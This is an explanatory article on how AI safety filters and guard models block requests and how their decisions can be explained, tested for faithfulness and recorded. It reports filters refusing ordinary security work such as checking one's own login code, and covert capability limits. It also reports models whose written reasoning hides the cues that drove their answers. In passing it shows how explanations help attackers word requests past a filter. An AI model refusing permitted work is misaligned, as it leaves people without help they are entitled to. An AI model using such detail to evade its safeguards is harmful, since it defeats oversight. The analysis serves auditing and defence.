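# Explaining a safety filter's decision to incident responders, auditors, refused users and red-teamers

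## What a safety filter decides, and who asks why

A safety filter is an automated check, separate from the main AI model, that allows, flags or blocks requests to the model or the model's outputs. Developers, the companies that make AI models, also train the models to decline harmful requests, and the filter is a backup for when that training fails. Some filters are small classifiers, programs that sort text into categories. Others are guard models, language models that a developer has trained or instructed only to judge content. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison Artificial Analysis made with the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes the job as deciding whether a piece of content is safe and, if it isn't, which policy it breaks.

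Filters make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is harmless content that the filter flags or blocks, and a false negative is harmful content that it lets through. A flag marks content as possibly breaking a rule, whether or not a block follows. People ask for explanations of both kinds of mistake and of many correct decisions.

Suppose a security engineer writes the login page for a company's website. Before release, the engineer pastes the code into an AI assistant and types, "Check my login code for weaknesses an attacker could use to get in." The filter blocks this ordinary request as a cyberattack risk. When Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the security veteran Matt Suiche found that even the words "write secure code" triggered the safeguards, SC Media reported, and Valentina Palmiotti of IBM complained that the model refused tasks as innocuous as reading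 a blog post. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has also warned that while it calibrates its filters, they may affect developers and security professionals.

### Where filters sit

The simplest place for a filter is in front of the model, where it can stop a request before the model uses any computing power on it. A filter behind the model checks the answer and catches harmful results from innocent-looking requests. Some filters judge the request and the answer together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on filters that protect Claude models, calls these *exchange classifiers*.

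A filter can also use the model's internal computations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that monitor activations, the numbers a model computes while it generates text. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer on the user's screen while a second check examines the content. The answer then either resumes or stops for good.

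Accounts are the widest unit. Anthropic summarizes individual interactions and then analyses the summaries together, which *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) presents as a way to find misuse that only shows in aggregate. One check of a login page means little, but one account checking login pages from a hundred companies in a week would look different, though each request on its own might be as harmless as the engineer's.

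Filters don't always finish before the user has an answer. OpenAI sometimes runs its slower reasoning filter alongside or after the reply to avoid keeping people waiting, according to its *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*. Someone investigating a flag from that filter may be looking at an answer the user has already read.

### A block is different from a refusal

A model writes its own refusal, as it writes any other answer, whereas a filter is a separate system that stops the exchange and sends the user a standard notice. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows both responses to one prompt that asked for working attack code against a published software flaw. The filter's notice stated that the chat had been flagged for possible cybersecurity risk, suggested rephrasing, and linked to a programme for verified security workers. The model's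 refusal specified what it would not write and offered several defensive substitutes, including a scanner for affected versions and rules for searching logs.

The user can learn something about the request from the refusal, but nothing about the filter. The filter is a separate system from the assistant, so if the engineer asks the assistant why the filter blocked the login code, the assistant can only guess unless the developer has passed it the filter's output.

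Operators, the organisations that run applications built on a model, can also confuse a filter's block with a model's refusal. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that both reach the operator with the same label, "refusal". A second field names the classifier that acted, but it can be empty.

Users may not notice some interventions. When Anthropic suspects that a user is trying to write spam or malware, it can add instructions to the model's prompt, and the user then receives what looks like a normal reply. People disagree about how far developers may go with such interventions. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that the company reversed course after AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". The complaint seems right in at least one respect, since people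 who don't know that a filter acted cannot ask why or appeal.

### One decision, step by step

The decision to block the login code begins with the **content** the filter takes in, which may be much more than the sentence the engineer typed. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the checks on Claude Opus 5 cover everything the model reads, including files, stored memory and web search results, so text the user never wrote can trigger them. The engineer's upload might include a test file full of typical attack strings, used to check that the login page rejects them.

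Next the filter turns the content into a **score**. Many systems do this in two stages, because checking every message carefully would take too much compute. OpenAI first runs a fast classifier that checks only whether the conversation is about cybersecurity or biology. Login code is about cybersecurity, so it goes on to a reasoning model, which matches the response to a list of threats and blocks it if it counts as high risk. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) instead uses the score to decide which exchanges need a second check. A probe, which is a small classifier that works on the model's activations, scores each exchange. If the score is below a cut-off τ₁ or above a higher cut-off τ₂, the probe's result is final. If the score falls between them, a language model that needs more compute makes the decision, so widening the gap sends more exchanges to that model and uses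 more compute. Two blocks that look identical can therefore come from different systems, and an explanation of one would be wrong for the other.

The **threshold** is the score above which the filter acts. A score of 0.83 does not necessarily mean an 83% chance of harm. Developers often set the threshold according to how many refusals they will tolerate. In one comparison, *Constitutional Classifiers++* tuned every filter to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

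Anthropic goes further and sets its cybersecurity filters to trigger on requests it knows are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin". A request has to look very clearly safe to get through, so fewer harmful ones do. The company made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Behind the score stands a **rule**. (In practice the rule comes first, since the developer trains the filter on it.) For Fable 5, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories:

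- prohibited use, such as writing ransomware, which the filters should always block;
- high-risk dual use, such as developing exploits or bypassing authentication, which they should also block until the company can limit access to people it trusts;
- low-risk dual use, such as finding weaknesses that other tools can already find, which they allow in many cases and block in many others;
- benign use, such as secure coding and debugging, which they should leave alone.

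The engineer's request is close to three of these. Fixing a known flaw in the login code is benign, looking for ordinary flaws is low-risk dual use, and working out how to get past the login resembles an authentication bypass. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, lists finding vulnerabilities in one's own source code among the things all users may do with its generally available models. Under that policy, the block is a false positive. It may also be what the safety margin was designed to produce, and an honest explanation would have to include both points.

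Finally, the filter takes an **action**. It can allow the request, flag it for later review, block it, or trigger a fallback, which passes the request to another, usually less capable, model. Fable 5 passes offensive cybersecurity requests to the older Opus 4.8 and tells the user so, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. In the chat applications, the conversation stays on Opus 4.8 until the user switches back, so even the engineer's next question, about the colour of a button, would go to the weaker model.

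Measures against an account are the most severe. OpenAI lists extra monitoring, stricter blocking, loss of access to some capabilities, and suspension or a ban. It also makes the model itself refuse more for accounts it rates as higher risk. Two people can therefore send the same message and get different results because of differences between their accounts.

### The forms an explanation can take

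The table gives eight forms, each applied to the engineer's request. The scores, wording and past cases are invented.

| Form | What it contains | The login-code block |
|---|---|---|
| Reason code | A short fixed label for the rule or policy area | "cyber" |
| Score with threshold | The filter's number, and the number above which it acts | 0.83, with a threshold of 0.70 |
| Highlight | A marking of the words said to have driven the decision | Check my login code for weaknesses **an attacker could use to get in** |
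| Rationale | A written account of the judgement | "The user asks how an attacker could pass a login check. Nothing confirms that the user owns the code." |
| Quoted rule | The text of the rule that the filter applied | "Block requests for ways around a login or other access control." |
| Similar past cases | Earlier decisions on comparable content, with their outcomes | A request to test a password-reset form: blocked, then allowed on appeal |
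| Counterfactual | The smallest change that would reverse the verdict | With "I should fix" in place of "an attacker could use to get in", the score drops to 0.41 and the request passes |
| Decision record | The stored facts from which someone can reconstruct the decision | Time, request number, content checked, filter version, score, threshold, rule, action |

The reason code and quoted rule would be the same for thousands of requests. A highlight or a counterfactual is specific to one request, which makes it more useful both to the engineer and to anyone trying to get an attack past the filter. The score shows how close the decision was, but means little without the threshold. Any of these explanations can be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect what produced the decision. For example, a rationale can be fluent but wrong about the cause.

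Operators today receive some of the least detailed explanations in the table. For a declined request, Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* documents a reason code and one sentence of text, such as that the request "could enable cyber harm". The response contains no score, highlight or quoted rule. The guide also states that harmless security work can trigger the "cyber" code, so an operator who receives it cannot tell whether the request came from an attacker or an engineer.

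### Who asks, and what they have to decide

The incident responder works on a security team and sees the filter's decision as an alert in a queue, where false alarms take up time just as real ones do. The responder can act on the alert, escalate it to someone with more authority or knowledge, or close it. In the login case, most of the information needed to decide is outside the request, such as whether the account belongs to an engineer who works on that website and what else the account has done today.

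Operators have the narrower problem of an application that has just failed a customer. They can retry on another model, change the application or complain to the developer, and even a bare reason code helps them choose. Anthropic recommends a fallback model for some categories, but for requests that ask a model to reproduce its internal reasoning, it tells operators to change the prompt instead. Operators first have to notice the block, and monitoring that counts errors will miss it because a refused request comes back marked as a successful response.

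A refused user can rephrase, appeal or leave. An engineer who suspects that the wording was at fault will rephrase, but on Opus 5 the original request stays in the conversation and can trigger the filter again, so Anthropic suggests editing the earlier message. If the task itself is off limits, rephrasing won't help. Anthropic's notice of a model switch should ideally let the user tell these situations apart, but the label "cyber" is too broad for that.

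An external auditor has to determine whether the filter is as good as its developer claims. This requires many of the filter's decisions, not just one blocked login page, and an independent judgement of each. The two most important measures are precision, the share of flags that are correct, and recall, the share of harmful content that the filter catches. An auditor would test claims such as Anthropic's statement that a new classifier blocks one reported attack technique in over 99% of cases, and its less precise admission that the same classifier flags harmless coding and debugging more often.

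That classifier exists because of red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weak points. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. A red-teamer wants to know which part of the defence failed and, later, whether the developer has fixed it. A plain block notice is nearly useless for this. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gave outside testers feedback on blocking decisions at different stages of its safeguards, which ordinary users don't get. These groups also affect one another, since the fix for what the Amazon researchers found made blocks like the engineer's more likely.

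### Three questions inside "why"

Someone who asks why the filter blocked the login code may want to know what caused the verdict, whether it was right, or what to do about it. In the invented figures, a phrase about attackers pushed the score past 0.70. The verdict was wrong under Anthropic's published rule because the code was the engineer's own. The engineer can reword the request, accept an answer from the weaker model, or report the mistake.

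A good answer to one of these questions may not answer another. The score and the highlight might accurately show what caused the decision, but not whether the policy forbids the request, which the engineer would still not know. A verdict can also be right for a poor reason. Suppose a filter blocks a real attack only because the message contains the word "exploit". The decision is correct, but the filter will also block a lecture on the history of exploits. An auditor who checked only whether the verdict was right would miss this fault. A red-teamer who looked for the cause would find it, and would know how to get past the filter by leaving the word out.

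Users and operators often care most about the remedy, and can sometimes act on it without learning the cause. A responder can't wait for a full explanation of the cause either, but has to judge whether the flag is right before doing anything to the account. If someone has stolen the engineer's account, the same harmless-looking request about a login page may be the first sign of it.

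## Producing an explanation and checking that it is true of the decision

According to the invented rationale for the login block, nothing confirms that the user owns the code. The engineer may find that reasonable, but if the filter would have blocked the same words with proof of ownership attached, the missing proof did not cause the block. The rationale would then be plausible, meaning convincing to a reader, but not faithful, meaning true of the decision. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) traces this distinction to Jacovi and Goldberg. Readers can judge plausibility themselves, but someone has to experiment on the filter to judge faithfulness.

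Papers on explainable filters measure up to three things: whether the verdict is accurate, whether the explanation agrees with one that a person or another model would give, and whether the explanation is faithful to the decision. They test faithfulness least often. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) observe in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* that guard models which write out their reasoning generally come with no faithfulness analysis.

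### Highlights computed from outside the filter

The oldest way to highlight the words behind a decision requires no access to the filter's internals. LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017) submit altered versions of the text and use the resulting scores to give each word a share of the responsibility for the original score. Methods that do this are called attribution methods.

LIME makes many copies of the request with random words missing and scores each copy. It then fits a simple sum to those scores:

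g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ

Here zᵢ is 1 if the copy keeps word i and 0 if it doesn't, and the weight wᵢ is the importance of word i. Copies closer to the original count for more in the fitting.

SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players. A word's importance is the average change in score when it is added to the text, taken over every order in which the words could be added. In an example with invented scores, the engineer's request scores 0.43 without the phrases "an attacker could use" and "to get in", 0.63 with only the first, 0.53 with only the second, and 0.83 with both. The first phrase raises the score by 0.20 if it is added first and 0.30 if it is added second, so its value is 0.25. The second raises it by 0.10 or 0.20, so its value is 0.15. Together, the two values account for the whole rise of 0.40. Of that rise, 0.10 appears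 only when both phrases are present, and SHAP splits it between them without showing that it depends on the combination.

Thirteen words have 8,192 possible subsets, and an uploaded file has far more, so in practice SHAP approximates rather than testing every subset. Both methods also test the filter on fragments that nobody would type, and its reaction to "Check login weaknesses use in" may be weak evidence of how it reacts to a full sentence.

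### Highlights from a classifier trained alongside the filter

Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, built the highlight into the filter. Their guard, LEG, uses an encoder network to turn each word into numbers that depend on its context. Two small classifiers share these numbers. One classifies the whole prompt and the other labels each word safe or unsafe. The largest version takes about 15 milliseconds per prompt.

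The word classifier had to be trained on examples with the unsafe words marked. The standard datasets lack these marks, so the researchers had the language model GPT-4o-mini add them. Because language models tend to accept the premise of a question, the researchers asked about each prompt twice, once why it was safe and once why it was unsafe. They used a prompt's word labels only if the model reached the correct verdict both times, and kept only the words that both answers named. For "Tell me how to hack into an account and steal personal data", those were "hack" and "steal personal data".

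LEG's highlights agreed well with GPT-4o-mini's labels on new prompts, as measured by F1, which is high only when precision and recall are both high. On the three test sets, LEG's largest version scored 79.6, 75.8 and 66.0, while SHAP scored 45.9, 39.9 and 21.5, and LIME scored lower still. The comparison doesn't establish Islam and Surdeanu's conclusion that attribution after the fact is less effective. They trained LEG to mark the words GPT-4o-mini would mark, then scored every method by how well it did so. LIME and SHAP were instead used to identify the words that influenced another classifier. If that classifier reacted to the word "how", a faithful explanation would highlight "how" and score lower if GPT-4o-mini hadn't marked it.

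A human expert also marked the unsafe words in 150 prompts. LEG's F1 against those marks was 66.1, 58.4 and 50.4. This is better evidence that people will find the highlights sensible, but it still isn't evidence of faithfulness.

For that, the researchers hid the words LEG had marked most confidently and ran the filter again. On the AEGIS2.0 test set, the F1 of its verdicts fell from 87.8 to 66.1 with one word hidden, 50.3 with two and 37.8 with three. On WildGuardMix it fell only from 88.0 to 77.7 with three words hidden, so many of those verdicts survived without the words that supposedly explained them. (Both results are for filters trained on the same dataset as the test.)

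The experiment has no control in which the researchers hid random words instead. Even with that control, a prompt without "hack" and "steal" may no longer be harmful, and any competent filter should then lower its score, however the highlighted words were chosen. The shared encoder makes the two classifiers more likely to respond to the same words, but doesn't guarantee it.

### Rationales written after the verdict

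A guard model can give its verdict before explaining it. *ThinkGuard* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that gives a label, then the categories of harm, then a critique. An operator who wants only the label can stop there to save time. This order also produced more accurate verdicts. With 15,000 training examples, the model scored 81.2% on the BeaverTails dataset, against 78.1% for a version that explained first.

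ThinkGuard writes its critique after its verdict, so the critique cannot have caused the verdict. At best the critique accurately reports how the model decided, but ThinkGuard's training gives little reason to expect that, because the larger models that wrote its example critiques had already been given the correct labels. In one sample output, a larger model had to explain why advice on riding the subway without paying came under a category that included violence, and it looked for a reason to fit the label: "Maybe because fare evasion can sometimes lead to confrontations." Wen and colleagues measured the accuracy of the labels but did not test whether the critiques were faithful.

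A similar problem appeared during the training of GuardAdvisor, a guard that passes its label and explanation to the main model as advice instead of blocking. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a reward for using the right keywords let the guard label a request harmful while its explanation argued that the request was harmless. The researchers replaced that reward with a language model that checks whether the label is correct and the explanation agrees with it. The finished guard's verdicts were right about 90.5% of the time, averaged over harmful and harmless inputs. Agreement between the label and the explanation is useful, but it doesn't show that the explanation is faithful to the decision. It also removes a warning sign, because a reader who sees the two contradict each other knows that something went wrong.

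### Rationales written before the verdict

A reasoning guard writes its reasoning first and then chooses a verdict using that text, so the reasoning can at least affect the outcome. Developers often make the training examples by giving a larger model the prompt and the correct label and asking it to justify the label. Islam and colleagues object that this trains a guard to justify a verdict that has already been decided. Their own guard, ARBITER, writes the strongest harmless reading of a prompt, then the strongest harmful one, and then compares them. For the login request, the harmless reading might be a developer checking code before release, and the harmful one an intruder looking for a way in. A responder could see which innocent explanation the guard used in its comparison and check it.

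Some reasoning guards also read the policy. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a written policy together with the content to judge, so an operator can change the rules without retraining the model, and the rationale can refer to the rule. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsisGuard*, describe the process as a chain from policy to rationale to verdict. They score the two links separately and combine the scores:

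S = λ · S₁ + (1 − λ) · S₂

S₁ measures whether the rationale applies the policy correctly, S₂ measures whether the verdict follows from the rationale, and λ sets the balance between them. An ordinary reasoning guard sometimes gave the verdict "safe" when its rationale identified a harm, and sometimes gave "unsafe" when its rationale supported a harmless reading. The second failure is as if the filter had written that the engineer was testing their own code and then blocked the request.

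ConsisGuard's training made both failures rarer, but its verdicts were only slightly better than those of GuardReasoner, an earlier reasoning guard, with an average F1 of 81.6 against 80.8 on five prompt benchmarks. The consistency score is based only on the text, so a rationale and a verdict can be fully consistent even if both result from something that neither mentions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, so part of their training also tries to link the internal computations behind the two.

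Other researchers save time by building guards that reason without writing their reasoning out. The guard in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) learns from written rationales but writes none when it decides. LR-Guard, from *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), can reconstruct a rationale on request. Its reconstructions closely resembled the rationales written by its teacher model, ARBITER, with similarity scores of 0.83 to 0.89. This shows that LR-Guard can reproduce ARBITER's rationales, but not that it decided for the reasons they give.

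### Structured grounds

A paragraph of prose is hard to check because it mixes facts, assumptions and rules. He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Guarding with Judgment*, separate them. Their guard, JudiAct, handles images as well as text and chooses between four actions: allow, warn, review and refuse. It records its judgement on five diagnostic dimensions:

- whether the image itself shows a hazard;
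- whether the image and the request are risky in combination;
- whether the user has a malicious or evasive intent;
- whether a rule requires intervention;
- whether a proposed answer would carry out the harm.

Before it fills these in, the guard writes three short items: a fact from the source, a condition on giving help, and a link to a rule. It marks each fact as observed, asserted or unknown. In the login case, the engineer's ownership of the code would be marked as asserted. The condition might be a missing premise, permission to test the site. The rule would be the one on cybersecurity, which forbids helping with unauthorized access and allows defensive work. The engineer could reply to this record by supplying the permission.

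JudiAct's F1 on requests, averaged over the four actions, was 75.3. Its score for the combined risk of image and request was only 52.7, so the recorded reasons can be wrong even when the action is right.

He and colleagues also tested whether the guard used what it wrote. They blanked one of the three items, left the original request in place and ran the final judgement again. The average F1 on requests fell by 0.8 points without the fact, 0.5 without the condition and 1.3 without the rule link. The middle figure is too small to distinguish from chance, and on proposed answers no item had a clear effect. The researchers take the drops as evidence that the guard relies on its written grounds. It does, a little. For someone who wants to trust the record, the more important point is how well the guard managed without them. It can still read the request, so it doesn't need its own summary. (An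 average can also hide individual verdicts that flipped in opposite directions.)

Their second test concerned the part of an image that the guard cites as evidence. Covering that part with grey lowered the guard's estimate of visual risk by 7.2 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for covering random areas of the same size. The LEG experiment lacked this control. However, the main test used only 11 images. The probability of the correct action showed no clear change, so the cited part affected one of the recorded grounds but may not have affected what the guard did.

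### Is a reasoned verdict worth the wait?

Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trained the same small language model in two ways on the same 127,465 examples. The version that wrote out its reasoning before the verdict had an average F1 score of 81.35, and the version that gave only the verdict had 81.42. On a second base model, reasoning lowered the score from 80.02 to 72.97, although Na treats that result as weaker evidence. LeanGuard, a still smaller classifier that processes the text in a single pass, scored 82.90. The published 1-billion-parameter GuardReasoner model scored 82.05 and used roughly a hundred times as much computation.

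The single-pass classifier, LeanGuard, also did better when false positives had to be rare. With thresholds set so that each filter flagged 1% of harmless content, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of the harmful content and the reasoning guard caught 10.1%. Na attributes the gap to the reasoning guard's scores, which cluster near 0 and 1. This clustering also affects explanations, because a responder can learn little from a score of 0.99 about how close the case was if nearly every flag scores 0.99.

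How long users wait for the reasoning is less clear. He and colleagues measured median times of 4.9 and 5.8 seconds for two image-capable versions of GuardReasoner. Islam and Surdeanu report 27 to 36 milliseconds for the text version, citing its developers. The models and hardware differ, but the gap is so large that the lower figure was probably calculated by dividing the time for a batch of requests by the number of requests in it. An operator should measure the delay on its own traffic, one request at a time.

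Na's results weaken the case for making every user wait for a rationale in the hope of a better verdict, but they don't rule out that reasoning sometimes helps. Na tested fairly small guards on standard benchmarks, and expects reasoning to be useful where a policy has several steps or conditions. Anthropic's four cybersecurity categories might be such a policy, since the right decision on the login code depends on who owns it and how far the test goes.

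Na suggests running a fast filter on everything and producing a rationale only when someone requests an audit trail. JudiAct already works partly this way, since it locates its evidence after choosing an action. This seems the sensible default for operators. But a rationale written on request is a reconstruction, and the notice should label it as one. An engineer can use it to identify the rule that probably applied, but it doesn't show an auditor why the filter blocked the request.

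### Why a plausible rationale can be false

Training is one reason a filter's rationale may not match what led to its decision. A model trained on thousands of good justifications for known labels learns to write them regardless of what led it to a label. For example, a filter might have learned that messages with uploaded code are often attacks, but its rationale would still be about intruders and permission because the rationales in its training data were.

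An explanation can also omit something that influenced the decision. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* describes a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues added cues to prompts that pushed language models towards particular answers. The models' step-by-step reasoning changed to support those answers but never mentioned the cues, so a reader would see nothing wrong with it. The same paper reports a finding from *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for faithful reasoning, that training that rewards a model for its results can make its reasoning less faithful without reducing its accuracy. A filter that makes better decisions therefore doesn't necessarily give truer explanations.

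The verdict may also be settled before the reasoning is written. Na had a reasoning guard write its reasoning several times for each input and took a majority vote. The verdict changed for only 5.08% of inputs. Na then trained a small classifier to predict the verdict from the guard's internal activations. The classifier's confidence that the content was harmful was about 0.67 both early in the reasoning and at the end.

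Na concludes that the guard had effectively decided before it wrote anything. The first experiment supports this only weakly, since ten juries hearing the same clear case could all convict after real deliberation. The second gives stronger support because it finds the verdict already present near the start, but it doesn't rule out that different reasoning would have changed the outcome. Testing that requires altering the reasoning, as *RFEval* does. It counts a model as faithful only if the reasoning and the answer take the same position and the reasoning causally influences the answer.

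### Check one: delete the highlighted words

A deletion test checks whether the filter would make the same decision without the highlighted words. The tester must be able to run the version of the filter that made the original decision, with the same threshold.

1. Score the original request, several times if the score varies.
2. Delete the highlighted words and score the rest. A large drop means that the filter depended on them.
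3. Score the highlighted words alone. If the score stays high, they were enough to cause the block.
4. Delete equally many words from outside the highlight, and repeat with different choices. These drops show what deletion does by itself.
5. Replace the highlight with neutral wording, so that the filter sees a normal sentence.

Researchers call the drop in step 2 comprehensiveness and the difference between steps 1 and 3 sufficiency. The table applies the test to the login request, where the highlight is "an attacker could use to get in" and the threshold is 0.70. All the scores are invented. The last row shows the score after removing text outside the highlight, the test file of attack strings that the engineer uploaded with the code.

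| What the filter receives | Score | Action |
|---|---|---|
| The original request with the upload | 0.83 | Block |
| The same without the highlighted words | 0.43 | Allow |
| The highlighted words alone | 0.52 | Allow |
| Three highlighted words deleted ("to get in") | 0.63 | Allow |
| Three other words deleted ("my login code") | 0.81 | Block |
| The highlight replaced by "I should fix" | 0.41 | Allow |
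| The original sentence without the test file | 0.58 | Allow |

The highlight does well on the main test. Deleting it lowers the score by 0.40. Deleting three words from inside it lowers the score by 0.20, compared with 0.02 for three words outside it, though a real test would need many more such comparisons. But the highlighted phrase alone isn't enough to cause a block, and removing the test file also gets the request through, so the highlight is true but incomplete. An engineer who saw only the highlight would reword the sentence without learning that the attack strings in the test file had contributed.

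Deletion can also make a faithful highlight look false. If a message contains both "exploit" and "attacker" and either word is enough for a block, deleting one leaves the block in place, even though that word influenced the decision. The test also cannot show whether the word should have influenced the decision. "Check my login code for weaknesses" is milder than the original request, so a lower score may be correct. Many testers will have no scores. An operator who receives only a reason code can see whether the block disappears, but not how much the score changed.

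### Check two: change only the stated reason

This check suits guards that write their reasoning before the verdict. The tester keeps the request as it is, edits one claim in the reasoning, and has the guard continue from the edit. In the login case, "Nothing confirms that the user owns the code" would become "The user has shown that they own the code." If the guard still blocks the request, ownership probably didn't decide the verdict, even if the rationale cited it. He and colleagues ran a milder version when they blanked their guard's written items. Reversing a reason is a harder test than removing it, because the guard can often infer a missing reason from the request.

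Editing a rationale written after the verdict can't show whether it is true of the decision, because the decision has already been made. The tester has to change the fact that the rationale cites, for example by attaching proof of ownership to the request, and see whether the filter then allows the request.

A changed verdict shows that the reasoning can influence the decision, but not where the reasoning came from. In the experiments by Turpin and colleagues, a hidden cue changed the reasoning itself, and a guard with that fault could easily pass this check. Training for consistency, as in ConsisGuard, may also teach a guard to follow whatever reasoning it is given. A failed check isn't conclusive either, since the guard may have ignored the edited claim because it contradicts the request. Few people outside the developer can run the check unless the model's weights are public, because users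 of a hosted filter can't rewrite its reasoning.

### Check three: predict the verdict on near variants

If an explanation is true, someone who has read it should be better at predicting what the filter does next. To test this, the tester writes variations on the request, changing one small thing each time, and runs them through the filter. For the login code, one variant might say "a tester" instead of "an attacker", another might concern a password-reset form, and a third might ask about a site that belongs to someone else. One group reads the explanation and predicts which variants the filter will block. A second group makes the same predictions without the explanation, because people can get many cases right by common sense alone. If, to use invented numbers, readers predict 15 of 20 verdicts correctly with the explanation and 14 without it, they have learned almost nothing about the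 filter from it.

The pairs of cases that He and colleagues built would make good material, since each pair changes one factor and has human-checked answers. When the change called for a different action, JudiAct got both cases right in 83% of pairs with a changed rule, but in only 31% of pairs with a changed image or request. A reader who relied on common sense to predict the guard's decisions would often have been wrong when the image or request changed.

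An explanation can predict a filter's verdicts well without being faithful. "It blocks anything that mentions attackers" might predict most verdicts on login code even if the filter was responding to the uploaded files that tend to come with such requests. The rule would fail on a request that mentioned attackers but had no file, and the tester would discover this only if the variants included such a request. An exact account of the filter's activations would be faithful, but most readers couldn't use it to predict anything. Testing predictions also doesn't show whether an explanation helps reviewers make better decisions, which takes a separate experiment.

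## Recording a decision so that it can be acted on and reconstructed

Testing an explanation requires the original request and the version of the filter that evaluated it. By the time someone asks, the developer may have deleted the request and replaced the filter. Operators need information sooner, because when the filter blocks the login code, their application must act immediately, using only the response from the developer's system.

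### What the operator receives

Applications send requests to Claude models through an API, an interface for programs. When a filter blocks a request there, the response includes these fields, according to Anthropic:

- `stop_reason` is "refusal". For a finished answer it would be "end_turn".
- `category` is the reason code. It can be "cyber", "bio", "frontier_llm" (help with building competing AI models), "reasoning_extraction" (attempts to make the model reproduce its internal reasoning) or "general_harms" (anything else in the usage policy).
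- `explanation` is one sentence for people to read.
- `recommended_model` sometimes names another model to try. It appears only if the operator has turned on automatic fallback, and it is empty unless the API had to skip the fallback, for example because the second model had reached its usage limit.
- `id`, `model` and `usage` identify the response and the model, and count the text processed.

A program should act on the category rather than the explanation. Anthropic warns that the explanation's wording is not stable, so code that searches it for "cyber harm" could stop working without notice. The operator should still store the explanation exactly as it arrived, because it may be the only record of what the user saw.

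The category and explanation can both be null (empty) when a block doesn't fit any named category. Anthropic describes null as a normal, permanent value, so there is no point in waiting for a reason. Operators who count blocks by category need a row for nulls, or their totals will be too low.

A block also counts as a successful response, so checks other than error monitoring can miss it too. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns that a refused request in a batch comes back as "succeeded". An operator who submits thousands of files for an overnight code review could see a 100% success rate even though some of the reviews are empty. In Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for running AI agents, a refused turn can have the stop reason "end_turn", so the operator also has to check the refusal details, though those can be null.

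The same guide lists the model's own written refusals as ordinary text, but Bricken and colleagues described them as arriving under the "refusal" label, so a careful operator will look for both.

Automatic fallback makes a block harder to see. If Fable 5's filter blocks the login request and Opus 4.8 answers it, the response looks like any finished answer, with "end_turn" as its stop reason and no refusal details. However, the `model` field names Opus 4.8, a marker in the content gives both models and the category of the block, and a list in the usage data has an entry for each attempt. An operator who counts only refusals would miss this block.

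The engineer's next question leaves even less of a trace. For about an hour after a fallback, the API can send later requests in the conversation straight to the second model. To do this, it stores the model's name and a hash of the conversation so far (a short string computed from data, which changes if the data changes). No filter has blocked these later requests, so they carry no marker. The only signs of the switch are the `model` field, which names the fallback model, and the list of attempts, which has an entry for that model and none for the requested one. If the engineer gets a poor answer about the colour of a button, the explanation is in the record of an earlier request.

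Other providers have returned more than a category. In 2025, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service rated content in four harm categories from safe to high severity and reported a blocked prompt as an error, which ordinary monitoring would catch. Google's Gemini API gave a block reason and a probability rating for each category. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails reported the filter's confidence and the strength setting the operator had chosen, the closest of the three to a score with its threshold. Unlike the code "cyber" alone, ratings like these would help an operator judge whether the login block was a close decision.

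### What a full record contains

The operator's response contains enough information to send the request to another model, but finding out what went wrong requires a decision record. The table shows a record for the login block, with invented values, and lists a question that each field is needed to answer.

| Field | Login block | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Request number and time | R-20817, 12 October 2026, 09:14 UTC | Which decision is the engineer complaining about? |
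| Account and application | Account 5530, normal risk level, code-review assistant | Is this request part of a pattern, and did the account's standing affect the result? |
| Content checked | Reference to an encrypted copy of the sentence, the login code and the test file, with a hash of each | What did the filter read? |
| Context seen | Operator's instructions, version 12; no earlier messages, memory or search results | Did text that the user never wrote contribute? |
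| Filter version and settings | Cyber filter 3.2, second stage, standard settings | Which system decided, and can anyone run it again? |
| Policy version | Cyber policy 7 | Which rules were in force that day? |
| Rule | "Block requests for ways around a login or other access control." | Was the verdict right under the rule that the filter applied? |
| Score | 0.83 | Did the filter react strongly or weakly? |
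| Threshold | 0.70 | How close was the request to getting through? |
| Verdict status | Valid verdict on the first attempt | Did the filter judge the request, or fail to produce a verdict? |
| Action | Blocked before any output, no fallback | What happened to the request? |
| Notice | Code "cyber", notice text 5 | What did the user learn about the block? |
| Reviewer changes | 13 October, reviewer 18: reversed as a false positive, ownership confirmed | Did anyone correct the decision, and on what grounds? |

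The record refers to the content without containing it, so staff can work with the other fields without reading the company's code. The hashes make later changes detectable. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) stored every input to the filters they tested, along with its hash, so that each record shows exactly what the filter received. After the developer has deleted the content, the hash can still confirm that a copy supplied by the engineer is the text the filter read. A hash doesn't hide short messages well, since anyone can hash likely sentences until one matches. Computing the hash with a secret key prevents this.

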